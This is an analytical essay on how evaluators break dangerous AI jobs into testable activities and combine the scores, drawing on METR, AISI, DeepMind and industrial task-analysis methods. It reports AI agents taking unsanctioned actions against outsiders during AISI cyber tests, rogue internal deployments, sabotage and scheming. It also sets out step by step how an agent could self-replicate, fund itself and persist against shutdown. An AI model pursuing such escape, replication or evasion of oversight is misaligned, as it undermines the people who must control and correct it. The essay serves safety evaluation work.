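# Limits of task decomposition for measuring how dangerous AI autonomy has become

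## What it means to measure dangerous autonomy by its parts

Task decomposition means splitting a job into smaller activities that an assessor can describe, test and score one at a time. Employers have done this with human work for decades. People who assess AI systems, usually called evaluators, now use it to judge whether a system could carry out a very harmful job without help, without letting it try. They test the system on each part and use the scores to infer whether it could do the whole job. That inference can make the system look more or less dangerous than it is. Evaluators work in AI companies, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and in non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

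In this field, autonomy means an AI system's pursuit of a goal through many steps without human direction at each step. A system that works this way is called an agent, and it is usually a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, browse the web and send messages. Evaluators worry most about long-horizon work, which would take a person hours, days or months and whose steps depend on one another. Building a house is long-horizon work, but correcting the spelling in ten thousand unrelated letters is not, even though it would take a person months, because a mistake in one letter does not affect the next. An activity is one piece of work that a decomposition produces, such as renting a server or debugging a training run (the long computation that turns data into an AI model).

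The scores matter because developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system has reached a danger threshold, a level of capability at which they require stronger safeguards or a halt. Some thresholds serve as early warnings, so a system can cross one while disaster is still unlikely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

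### The jobs that evaluators fear

The easiest of these jobs to picture is an AI system copying itself and keeping the copies running. An agent would have to obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would then need to get computers and the money to pay for them, install itself, and stay in place once people started looking for it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks simplified versions of these activities with a set of tests called RepliBench. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers a variant that could begin inside the company that built the system. In this variant, called a "rogue deployment", a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

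Automating AI research is a less obvious danger, since the work is ordinary and legal. An agent would choose experiments, write the code, run the training and interpret the results to produce a better AI system, which could then do the same job faster. The worry is that new systems might arrive too quickly for people to test and understand each one before the next.

An agent can commit sabotage without escaping. It does legitimate work badly on purpose, or slips something harmful into it, while appearing to cooperate. The damage may come later. For example, a model in use today could weaken a company's safety systems and leave an opening that a later model exploits.

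How close AI systems are to dangerous autonomy depends on the job. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI agents had already broken into other people's computer systems and broken out of their own containment. He thought full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from within were still hypothetical, but perhaps close. Evaluators therefore have to judge jobs that no one has yet seen an AI system finish.

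### Why evaluators test parts

Evaluators could instead give an agent the whole job and observe it, but this can take too long. One run is weak evidence, because the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time, and AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. Ten runs are practical for a task of an hour or two but hardly so for a research programme, especially if human experts must do the same work for comparison.

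Grading is even harder. It is easy to check whether an agent has rented a server, but experts can disagree about whether it has done a good year's research, just as they disagree about their own colleagues. Researchers who test longer tasks often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which they estimate that a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

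The tests themselves can also be dangerous. AISI tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, because a real attacker would have the same. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators had run one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Each restriction, however, takes the test a little further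 from the conditions that made it informative.

Researchers cannot ethically test some tasks in full, however secure the laboratory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people to do harm, recommends using proxy tasks, which are acceptable to test and require similar abilities. It warns that results on proxies do not always predict what happens in real situations. As a safeguard, it suggests measuring how similar tasks are to one another, and extending a finding to dissimilar tasks only if the proxy first predicts results on similar ones, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy could meet this threshold with almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

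Measuring the parts has advantages, too. An agent will probably manage to buy computing power before it can run a hidden network of copies, so rising scores on the parts give some warning. Outsiders can also audit the measurements. Google DeepMind published its tests and its argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could therefore examine the argument claim by claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. A developer's overall impression that a model seemed harmless would be hard to review in such detail.

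### Two ways to argue from the parts to the whole

With the scores in hand, an evaluator can try to show that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. The rule-out argument is the inference that a system which fails a necessary activity cannot do the whole job. The rule-in argument is the inference that a system which passes every activity can do the whole job. Write J for "the system can do the job" and A₁ to Aₙ for "the system can do activity 1" and so on. The rule-out argument then needs the premise

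J → Aᵢ

for some activity i that the system fails, and the rule-in argument needs

(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → J.

The logic is sound in both cases, but the tests provide evidence only about the A's. The arrows come from a theory of how the harm would happen, and repeating the same tests, even a thousand times, does not confirm them.

The premises also call for different lists of activities. If a list includes only strictly indispensable activities, failing any of them counts against dangerous autonomy, but the list may be far too short for passing it to show much. Adding useful but dispensable activities makes passing the whole list stronger evidence of dangerous autonomy, but failing one of the added activities doesn't rule it out.

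Safety researchers have worked out the rule-out argument, which they call an "inability argument", in the most detail. It is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues built one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They break the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each naming an attacker, a form of harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They pick the risk models that demand the least skill, reasoning that a system of no use even there is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. From these they derive proxy tasks, such as the hacking exercises known as capture-the-flag, and test the system on them.

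Evaluators who break a claim about dangerous autonomy into parts must also claim that the breakdown is comprehensive, and if they test a proxy task instead of the real activity, they must claim that the test is representative. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists further conditions. The system must still fail the proxy tasks after extra training aimed at them, that training must reliably bring out whatever ability the system has, and the inability must last as long as the system is in use. The red team, which plays the attacker and lists harmful strategies, must also be about as good at finding such strategies as the system and its users are, which gets harder as systems improve.

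The most important assumption is that the failed activity is necessary and has no substitute. For example, an agent that cannot pass the identity check that a bank or cloud provider runs on new customers cannot buy a server in the usual way, but it might still use a stolen account or pay a person to open one. Its failure rules out the job only if there is no other route.

The rule-in argument assumes that the job needs nothing beyond the listed activities. When that is false, the evaluator overstates the danger, and a developer may withhold or restrict a system that could not have done the harm. A false premise in the rule-out argument leads the evaluator to clear a dangerous system. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers were largely relying on inability arguments, stated or unstated, to justify treating their systems as safe, so current practice was most exposed to this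 second error.

### What gets lost between the activities

Most jobs need more than the sum of their activities, and three of the other things they need come up often. Integration is making the results of separate activities fit together, including noticing and repairing earlier mistakes. Someone fitting a kitchen may measure, saw and drill well and still end up with a worktop that stops short of the wall because one early measurement was two centimetres out. A good fitter catches that error before cutting. Judgment is deciding what to do, or whether a result is good, when no quick and clear check exists, as when a parent decides whether a child's fever warrants a trip to hospital. Coordination is adjusting one's work to that of other people or AI agents whose work depends on it. For example, two people carrying a sofa down a winding staircase have to turn together as well as lift their own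 ends.

An evaluator who tests only the separate steps of a job will credit a system with the whole job when it can do only the steps. AISI found this gap when it tested models on designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. Designing one means identifying the right DNA sequences, retrieving them, assembling them and formatting the result. Models released up to October 2025 could find and retrieve sequences from online databases on fairly vague instructions, but they struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Newer models may well have overcome this problem, but a retrieval score alone would not have shown it. Similarly, two models had passed 60% on AISI's simplified self-replication tests by summer 2025, but AISI still thought success unlikely in the real world, where an agent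 would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

The choice of activities can also bias the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker where the work required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. Test designers have good reason to prefer work that is easy to verify, so their lists will tend to favor what agents do best and overstate the danger of any job that depends on outwitting people who are watching. That weakness may not last long, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

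### When the danger is greater than the scores suggest

A system may also fail the job as defined and still do harm, because the harm required only some of the job's activities. METR, for example, concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. An evaluator who defined the job as surviving a determined shutdown attempt would have correctly recorded a failure, but missed the possibility of unauthorised agents working inside an AI company until someone found them.

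Barrett and colleagues disputed DeepMind's argument that a misaligned system could do severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. The reviewers looked for cases of great harm that involved no stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

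The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers adopted as one mark of severe harm, so the argument depends on the CrowdStrike case. DeepMind could also reply that an accident is different from a campaign, and that an agent with a longer plan would have to survive the investigation afterwards. This seems fair, but it supports the claim only for harm that takes a long time to carry out. The reviewers also doubted how much the failed tests proved. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

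Harm can also come by a route that nobody listed. The AISI challenge of July 2026 measured whether agents could solve a security problem. Along the way, some of them took actions affecting outsiders that were not part of the problem. A tally of solved and unsolved runs would not have shown those actions; the security team found them by looking at network traffic. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. They can list and test known kinds of cyberattack, but the relevant risk models for novel ones may be impossible to foresee, so for those they rely on watching for attacks after release and revising the safety case when they find one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same limit on the rule-out argument in terms of pathways to catastrophe. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from its pathway, but no conclusion about overall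 risk follows until someone has examined the other pathways and the weaknesses they share.

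## Breaking a job into activities

People who designed training for factory workers had to divide jobs into activities long before anyone tested an AI system, and they learned how much depends on the way a job is divided. Two lists of activities can describe the same job, yet an agent can pass one and fail the other. The result depends on where the evaluator separates one activity from the next, how small the activities are, and whether anyone records how each leads to the next.

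### Goals, plans and a rule for stopping

In the 1950s, machines took over much of the physical effort in industry and left people with the mental work of monitoring and controlling them. Analysts mostly used time-and-motion study, which breaks work into movements and suits jobs whose movements hardly vary. It was little help in a chemical plant, where an operator might do almost nothing for an hour and then have to work out why a temperature was rising. In 1967, Annett and Duncan described an alternative called hierarchical task analysis, which they and their colleagues developed to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries.

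Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into subgoals and adds plans for when to pursue each one. Annett's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) explains that the analyst starts from the goal rather than a list of actions because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes. The goal should be a state that someone can check. Suppose an AI agent's job is to keep a copy of itself running on rented computers. The goal might be that, on any given day, a working copy is running on a machine the agent pays for. The subgoals might be to get money, rent a machine, install the copy and keep it running.

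Each goal belongs to an operation, the method's basic unit, which also has an input (the circumstances that activate the goal), an action, and feedback (the sign that the worker has reached the goal). For restarting the copy, the input is that the copy has stopped responding, the action is to start it again, and the feedback is that it responds. An evaluator who keeps only the action will test whether the agent can restart a copy, but not whether it would notice that the copy had stopped.

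A plan may be a fixed sequence, a decision ("if this happens, do that") or an instruction to do several things at once. Annett and his colleagues have written plans with symbols, including > for "then" and + for "at the same time as". A plan for the running copy might be:

The AI first gets money, then rents a machine, then installs the copy. After that, it keeps the copy running while getting more money. If it loses the machine, it rents another and repeats the steps that follow.

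Much of the difficulty is at the end of that plan. The agent has to keep earning money while it looks after the copy, and it has to notice when it has lost the machine. Neither requirement is apparent from the names of the four activities alone.

The analyst drafts the hierarchy fairly late in the procedure. The analyst first decides what the analysis is for, then agrees with the people involved on the goals and on what would count as reaching them, and chooses sources such as interviews, manuals and accident records. The subgoals under each goal must cover it completely without overlapping. The people involved then check the draft, often several times, because they tend to remember exceptions as they go. Finally, the analyst picks out the operations that matter most for the purpose of the analysis, proposes explanations for likely failures and, if possible, tests those explanations.

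Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout that shows why the exceptions matter. It lists five main operations: setting up the till, dealing with customers' purchases, closing the till, cleaning the conveyor belt and calling a supervisor. The cashier cleans the belt mid-shift only if something spills, and calls the supervisor only for a problem the cashier cannot solve. Someone who watched the till for an ordinary hour could miss both operations.

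An analyst could keep splitting operations down to the movement of a finger. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when the probability of failure, p, multiplied by the resulting loss, c, is acceptably low. Suppose the agent overlooks one bill in a hundred, and each time the copy goes offline for 50 hours. Then p × c is half an hour per bill, and if that is acceptable, the analyst leaves "pay the bill" whole. If a missed bill would instead destroy the only copy, the loss is much greater, and it makes sense to examine noticing the bill, having the money and confirming the payment separately. Analysts often have to estimate both p and c.

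The right depth also depends on who does the work, since a training course for novices needs far more detail than a new procedure for experienced staff. This makes the right depth hard for AI evaluators to judge, because some things that are easy for people are hard for agents, and the reverse. Evaluators also want to avoid misjudging the agent, whereas factory managers want to prevent operators' mistakes. An evaluator could therefore adapt the rule by letting p be the probability that a test gives the wrong idea of the agent's ability, and c the severity of the consequences of acting on it.

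The case for splitting rests partly on a principle that Chapanis set out in 1951. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, the variance of the total error is the sum of the components' variances:

σ²(total) = σ²(a) + σ²(b) + σ²(c) + …

Variance, a measure of spread, grows with the square of an error's size, so an analyst gains most by finding and fixing the largest sources of error. But when errors are correlated, the total variance also includes twice the covariance of each pair, which is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, as they often do in long-horizon work. For example, an agent that underestimates how much memory the copy needs may rent too small a machine and also set aside too little money. An analyst who studies the two activities separately will measure both errors but miss that they occur together.

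### Coarse and fine grain

The table below splits the four activities of the running example into sixteen smaller ones.

| Coarse activity | Finer activities | What later work needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Get money | Find paid work; do it; collect payment; keep accounts | Enough money, in a form that the provider accepts |
| Rent a machine | Choose a provider; open an account; choose a machine; pay | A machine that suits the copy, and login details that the agent can find again |
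| Install the copy | Transfer the files; set up the software; start the copy; check that it responds | A copy that restarts reliably, and notes on how to repair it |
| Keep it running | Watch for faults; repair them; pay bills; move if necessary | Enough time and money to start again elsewhere |

Sixteen activities make 120 pairs (16 × 15 ÷ 2), and in any pair one activity might depend on the other. If the evaluator groups the sixteen into four coarse activities of four each and tests each coarse activity whole, the agent has to deal with the 24 pairs inside the groups, but the test leaves out the other 96. Testing all sixteen separately leaves out all 120. Most of the pairs probably don't matter, but it is hard to know in advance which ones do.

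When an evaluator splits a job into large activities, the tests mainly miss dependencies that take a long time to show. An agent that rents an extravagant machine passes "rent a machine", and the mistake would only matter months later, when the money ran out. When the activities are small, the tests also miss dependencies that would show within minutes, such as having to save a login in order to use it in the next step. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes failures of this kind. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet and then couldn't work out how to access its credentials. Another was setting up a rented server but did not save the key to a file. If the researchers had tested "create a wallet" and "use a wallet" separately, and supplied the credentials for the second, the first agent might have passed both.

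When splitting a job into activities loses the dependencies between them, an agent usually looks more dangerous than it is. Splitting the job into small activities can also make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because the list prescribes one route. The agent gets no credit for finding another route, and it cannot go back and choose differently after something goes wrong.

One sensible response is to adjust how finely the job is divided after seeing the first results. When an agent fails an activity, the evaluator can split the activity further to find where the agent got stuck and whether it could get around the obstacle. When an agent passes several activities, the evaluator can join them and see whether it still passes.

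### Lists of tasks without plans

Hierarchical task analysis is a poor way to compare jobs, because the analyst makes a new hierarchy for each one. Employers and career advisers who need comparisons often use a task inventory, a list of the tasks people in an occupation do, usually with ratings. The US Department of Labor sponsors one for the whole economy, called O*NET. Release 31.0, dated August in O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), contains 18,838 task statements, each attached to a particular occupation.

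The tasks also have to be described in a common vocabulary. An earlier government dictionary described each occupation in its own terms, and critics objected that this gave no common language for different jobs, according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). In the current database, analysts link the task statements to 2,087 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 332 intermediate activities and then into a small set of general ones. For example, "Study details of musical compositions" comes under "Study details of artistic productions", which comes under "Getting Information". There are 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, so each detailed activity is linked to eleven or twelve tasks on average. This grouping makes jobs easier to compare, but it leaves out the details specific to each task.

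The closest human counterpart to the running example is a systems administrator. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists maintaining computer networks and operating consoles to monitor their performance among that occupation's tasks. Administrators know that these tasks are connected, since monitoring is how they find out that something needs maintenance, but the list doesn't show the connection. O*NET's data dictionary (2026) has fields for each task's relevance, importance and frequency, but none for what triggers it or what has to come before it. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance. The frequency scale runs from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

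The accuracy of workers' task ratings is disputed, but even perfect frequency ratings would be a bad guide to dangerous autonomy, because rare tasks may decide the outcome. An agent that keeps a copy of itself running might have to rebuild it from scratch only once a year, but if it can't, it can't continue the job. An evaluator who weighted activities by frequency would give that failure little weight and overstate the danger.

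Hansen, Norton and colleagues (2014), in *O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report*, describe how they revised the detailed activities for career exploration and other human resources uses. Someone choosing a career wants to know what accountants do, but doesn't need to know the order in which they do it. The missing plans become a problem only when someone uses such a list to predict whether one worker or AI system could do the entire job.

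### How AI evaluators have made the cut

Kinniment and colleagues at METR were among the first to break a dangerous job for AI agents, "autonomous replication and adaptation", into activities. To do this job, a system has to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The researchers left out escaping from the developer so that the definition would still be useful if someone stole the model.

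The researchers chose twelve tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student (they intercepted the emails). The tasks had to be easier than the whole job, because a rule-out argument needs the premise that a system able to replicate and adapt in the real world should be able to do most or all of them. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time, each attempted every task once. They succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, and none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of the job, but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation. Agents have since become far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but later evaluators have faced the same choices.

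The most consequential choice was to give the agents working login details for most tasks. The agents often failed to create accounts with web services, and if every task had begun with that step, this one weakness would have decided nearly all the results. Wanting varied evidence was a good reason to supply the logins, but it meant that in most tasks the agents could use a service without first having to gain access to it. The researchers also supplied a debit card for the phishing task, and none of the twelve tasks required the agent to earn the money it later spent.

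The longer tasks still contained many dependencies. In one phishing run, the agent asked a helper agent to research the target but did not mention the university. The helper researched someone else with the same name, and the agent then wrote an email tailored to the wrong person. A test of the writing alone, with a correct profile of the target, would not have revealed this mistake. In another run, an agent had to make sure that its own controlling program would always restart. While testing its solution, it tried to stop that program, which would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on the machine instead of a stand-in.

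METR took a different approach in an example protocol of March 2024, which sorts tasks by how long they take a person. There are seven levels, numbered from 0 to 6, and level L contains tasks of between 4ᴸ and 4ᴸ⁺¹ minutes. Answering a quick research question is at level 0, for example, and replicating a machine-learning paper is at level 4, which runs from about 4 to 16 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

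H = 4ᴸ / 60

An agent with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale.

Sorting tasks by length is useful because an agent that works for many hours has to make and follow its own plan. But the score doesn't show how the tasks would fit together in a harmful job. METR acknowledged that it ignored how relevant each task was to the risk, and it treated threat modelling, which means working out what an agent would have to do to cause harm, as a separate step. It also considered most of the tasks routine work that a model would have to do reliably. A model that managed them only 10% of the time would be very unlikely to complete a job that required dozens of them.

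Black and colleagues introduced AISI's RepliBench in 2025, and its separate tests suggested that the models of the time were not capable of autonomous replication. Pan and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They pointed out that METR's twelve tasks did not test replication end to end, and used a few integrated scenarios instead.

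Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the two studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated Pan's evidence as making autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and Black's as making it "weakly implausible", and called the overall case "speculative". They considered the studies complementary because one covers many separate activities and the other examines a few scenarios in more depth. Neither study showed a system repeatedly replicating itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to get resources and avoid detection.

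The two studies also left out different parts of the job. RepliBench omitted the connections between activities. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Pan's agents already had access to the machine where they were to install the copy. If getting access is the hard part, Pan's result overstates what the agents could have done alone. Even an integrated test therefore requires someone to decide where the job begins and ends.

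The Palisade researchers started their test at an earlier step. A model gained access to a new machine and installed a complete working copy of itself there, and the copy then did the same, across three successive machines. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts, while the older GPT-5 never did. This shows that a model can now carry out the parts of replication in sequence, at least under test conditions. Uuk and colleagues' verdict does not take this result into account, because they assessed only studies they had found by August 2025.

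Some evaluators also test separately whether a model can keep a copy running. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, grade models separately for replication and persistence, and found that the models they tested faced significant obstacles to persistent replication, including trouble retaining context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduced a scenario in which an automatic process regularly shuts down some of the agent's deployed services. This restores a conditional step from the running example's plan, because the agent has to respond to losing a machine. Most task suites have few such steps, and they test an agent's ability to follow a plan mainly in their longer tasks.

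### Signs of a bad cut

An activity's score is suspect if the activity starts with cleaner material than the real preceding activity would have produced, such as a correct profile of the target, a working login or a machine of exactly the right size. Evaluators can measure the effect by running the activity twice, once with the prepared material and once with whatever the same agent produced in the step before. If the success rate falls from 90% to 60%, about three in ten attempts succeeded only because of the prepared material, and the original score overstated what the agent could do unaided.

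Evaluators can also check the list by shuffling it. If the activities make equal sense in any order, the list omits the plan, and the tests probably don't depend on it either. A list without exceptions is also suspect, because real jobs include problems like the spill on the conveyor belt, and an agent that has faced only the normal sequence has not shown that it can handle them.

The way a test ends also affects the score. In the 2023 experiments, a run normally ended when the agent decided it was done, so an agent could fail by misjudging its own work. If the software instead stops the test as soon as the right answer appears, the agent never has to recognise success. This removes the feedback from the operation, and the score will again be too high.

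Overlapping activities can also make an agent look less capable than it is. If ten activities all begin with opening an account, an agent that cannot open one fails all ten, even if it might do the rest of the work well once a person had opened the account for it.

A good way of dividing a job into activities can also become outdated as models gain new abilities. One of the twelve tasks from 2023 was to count the dogs in a picture. The researchers expected agents to succeed by finding suitable software or asking a person, so the task tested resourcefulness. A model that can view images can count the dogs directly, and evaluators who kept the task would credit it with resourcefulness it didn't need to use.

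## Scoring the activities and combining the scores

Once evaluators have scored each activity, they need to turn the scores into a probability that the system could do the whole job. The simplest way is to multiply the scores, but that is correct only under certain assumptions.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose that keeping a copy running takes ten activities in a fixed order, and that an agent completes each of these steps 90% of the time. It gets one attempt at each and has to complete all ten. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the agent finishes the job with probability

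0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. Most agents can try again, though. If the agent gets one retry per step, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Its chance of finishing rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

Retries are often less useful than that. An agent that failed because it misread a provider's instructions may well misread them again. If a first failure raises the chance of a second from 10% to 55%, the agent fails a step 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5% of the time and finishes the job 57% of the time (0.945¹⁰). An evaluator who assumed independent retries would overstate the danger.

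If the agent has no retries and always fails one step because it cannot pass a provider's identity check, the product is zero. This understates the danger if the agent has another way to get a server. If that other way works 30% of the time, the agent's real chance of finishing is 0.9⁹ × 0.3, or 12%, so the zero is not a good basis for a rule-out argument.

Even without retries or other routes, an agent that scores 90% on each of ten steps could finish the whole job anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. It finishes 90% of runs if the failures all fall in the same tenth of the runs, and none if each tenth of the runs fails at a different step. Multiplying the scores gives about 35%, but this assumes that the steps fail independently.

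### How nuclear engineers handled dependence

The 55% figure comes from a formula in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst using THERP splits a procedure into steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and draws a tree that branches wherever the operator could succeed or fail. The analyst looks up an error probability for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for the chance that someone catches the error. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path through the tree to get the probability of that outcome.

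An operator who has just made one mistake is more likely to make another, especially if the two actions are close together and similar, so Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the probability that the second action would fail if it were independent of the first. The last column applies each level to the ten-step job with one retry per step.

| Dependence | Chance that the retry fails | If N is 10% | Chance of finishing the job |
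|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 90% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 86% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 79% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 57% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 35% |

High dependence puts the probability of failure halfway between N and certain failure. Moderate dependence puts it one seventh of the way, and low dependence one twentieth. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgment, so an evaluator who applies them to AI agents gets a useful range of possibilities rather than a measurement.

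There is some evidence that repeated attempts by AI agents are dependent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR data in which agents attempted the same task several times. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. But each attempt started from scratch. An agent that retries within a run can see what went wrong, which might help it or lead it to repeat the mistake.

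Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studied industrial safety, objected to starting with the steps. He argued that errors depend more on the context in which people work, such as how much time they have and how many goals they are pursuing at once. His model has four modes of control: strategic, tactical, opportunistic and scrambled. An operator in the scrambled mode chooses actions almost at random and is likely to get even easy steps wrong. THERP does adjust for stress and similar conditions, but only after the analyst has given each step its own error rate.

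Hollnagel's objection affects the arithmetic. Suppose an agent attempts a ten-step task many times. In half of its runs it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, but in the other half something confuses it and the rate drops to 81%. Its average score on every step is 90%. It finishes 90% of the smooth runs and 12% of the confused ones, or 51% overall. Multiplying the averages gives only 35%, which understates the danger. Dependence between steps can therefore raise the chance of finishing. Retries, however, are less useful when attempts at the same step depend on each other.

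### Estimating rare successes from milestones

When an agent almost never completes a job, evaluators cannot measure its success rate directly. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 10,000 full runs to see one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get around this by dividing long tasks into milestones. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and combined the results:

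P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ after M₁) × P(M₃ after M₁ and M₂) × …

Each term in this formula is the chance of passing a milestone given that the agent has passed the ones before, so the milestones don't need to be independent. The formula does assume that there is only one route through the task, and that the prepared starting points resemble the situations the agent would have created for itself.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks that the agents could sometimes complete. The study ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, the actual rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. When any run that ended with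 the right answer counted, the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success because the agents were reaching the answer by routes that the milestones left out. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another, which should have favored the method, so they expected larger errors on more realistic work.

They started later milestones from the agent's own successful work, whereas Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. The good results under strict grading therefore provide little evidence about whether a human's tidy solution is a fair starting point for an agent.

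Phuong and colleagues had another method for agents that could not pass a milestone. The model proposed several possible next actions, and a human expert went down the list, starting with the one the model was most likely to produce, and chose the first that would make progress. If the expert chose the action in position i, the method multiplied the estimated chance of success by

1 / (i × (i + 1))

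This factor is one half even when the expert accepts the model's first choice, so a task with ten easy actions gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024, even if the agent would have got them all right unaided. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates correlated little with actual success rates and were consistently too low. Both methods therefore tended to make agents look less dangerous than they were.

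A record with no successes is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In one of DeepMind's tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make in the real world before its chance of finishing the job might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the number is at least 169, and a computer-assisted proof raised this bound to 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the number is only 10.

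In the running example, an agent that loses its rented machine may still have its money and files, so an evaluator who assumed that it starts again from nothing would understate the danger. Keeping progress makes a large difference because the agent no longer needs an unbroken run of successes. If it passes each of k milestones with a small probability p, its chance of finishing within a large number of attempts B is roughly B × pᵏ when failures erase all progress and (Bp)ᵏ / k! when they erase none.

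The calculation also assumes that the agent has no shortcuts, does not improve with practice, and never does better in the real world than from the prepared starting points. It further assumes that success on different steps has no hidden common cause. Suppose one computer network in ten has old software that makes both steps of an attack easy, and the agent fails both steps on all the other networks. The agent will score 10% on each step, and multiplying the scores gives 1%, but it completes the attack on 10% of networks.

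### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Evaluators rarely have a list of steps for every long task, so some have tried to predict success from a task's length alone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work takes a human. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is the same as the agent's 50% time horizon, T₅₀. The chance of completing a task of length t is

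S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

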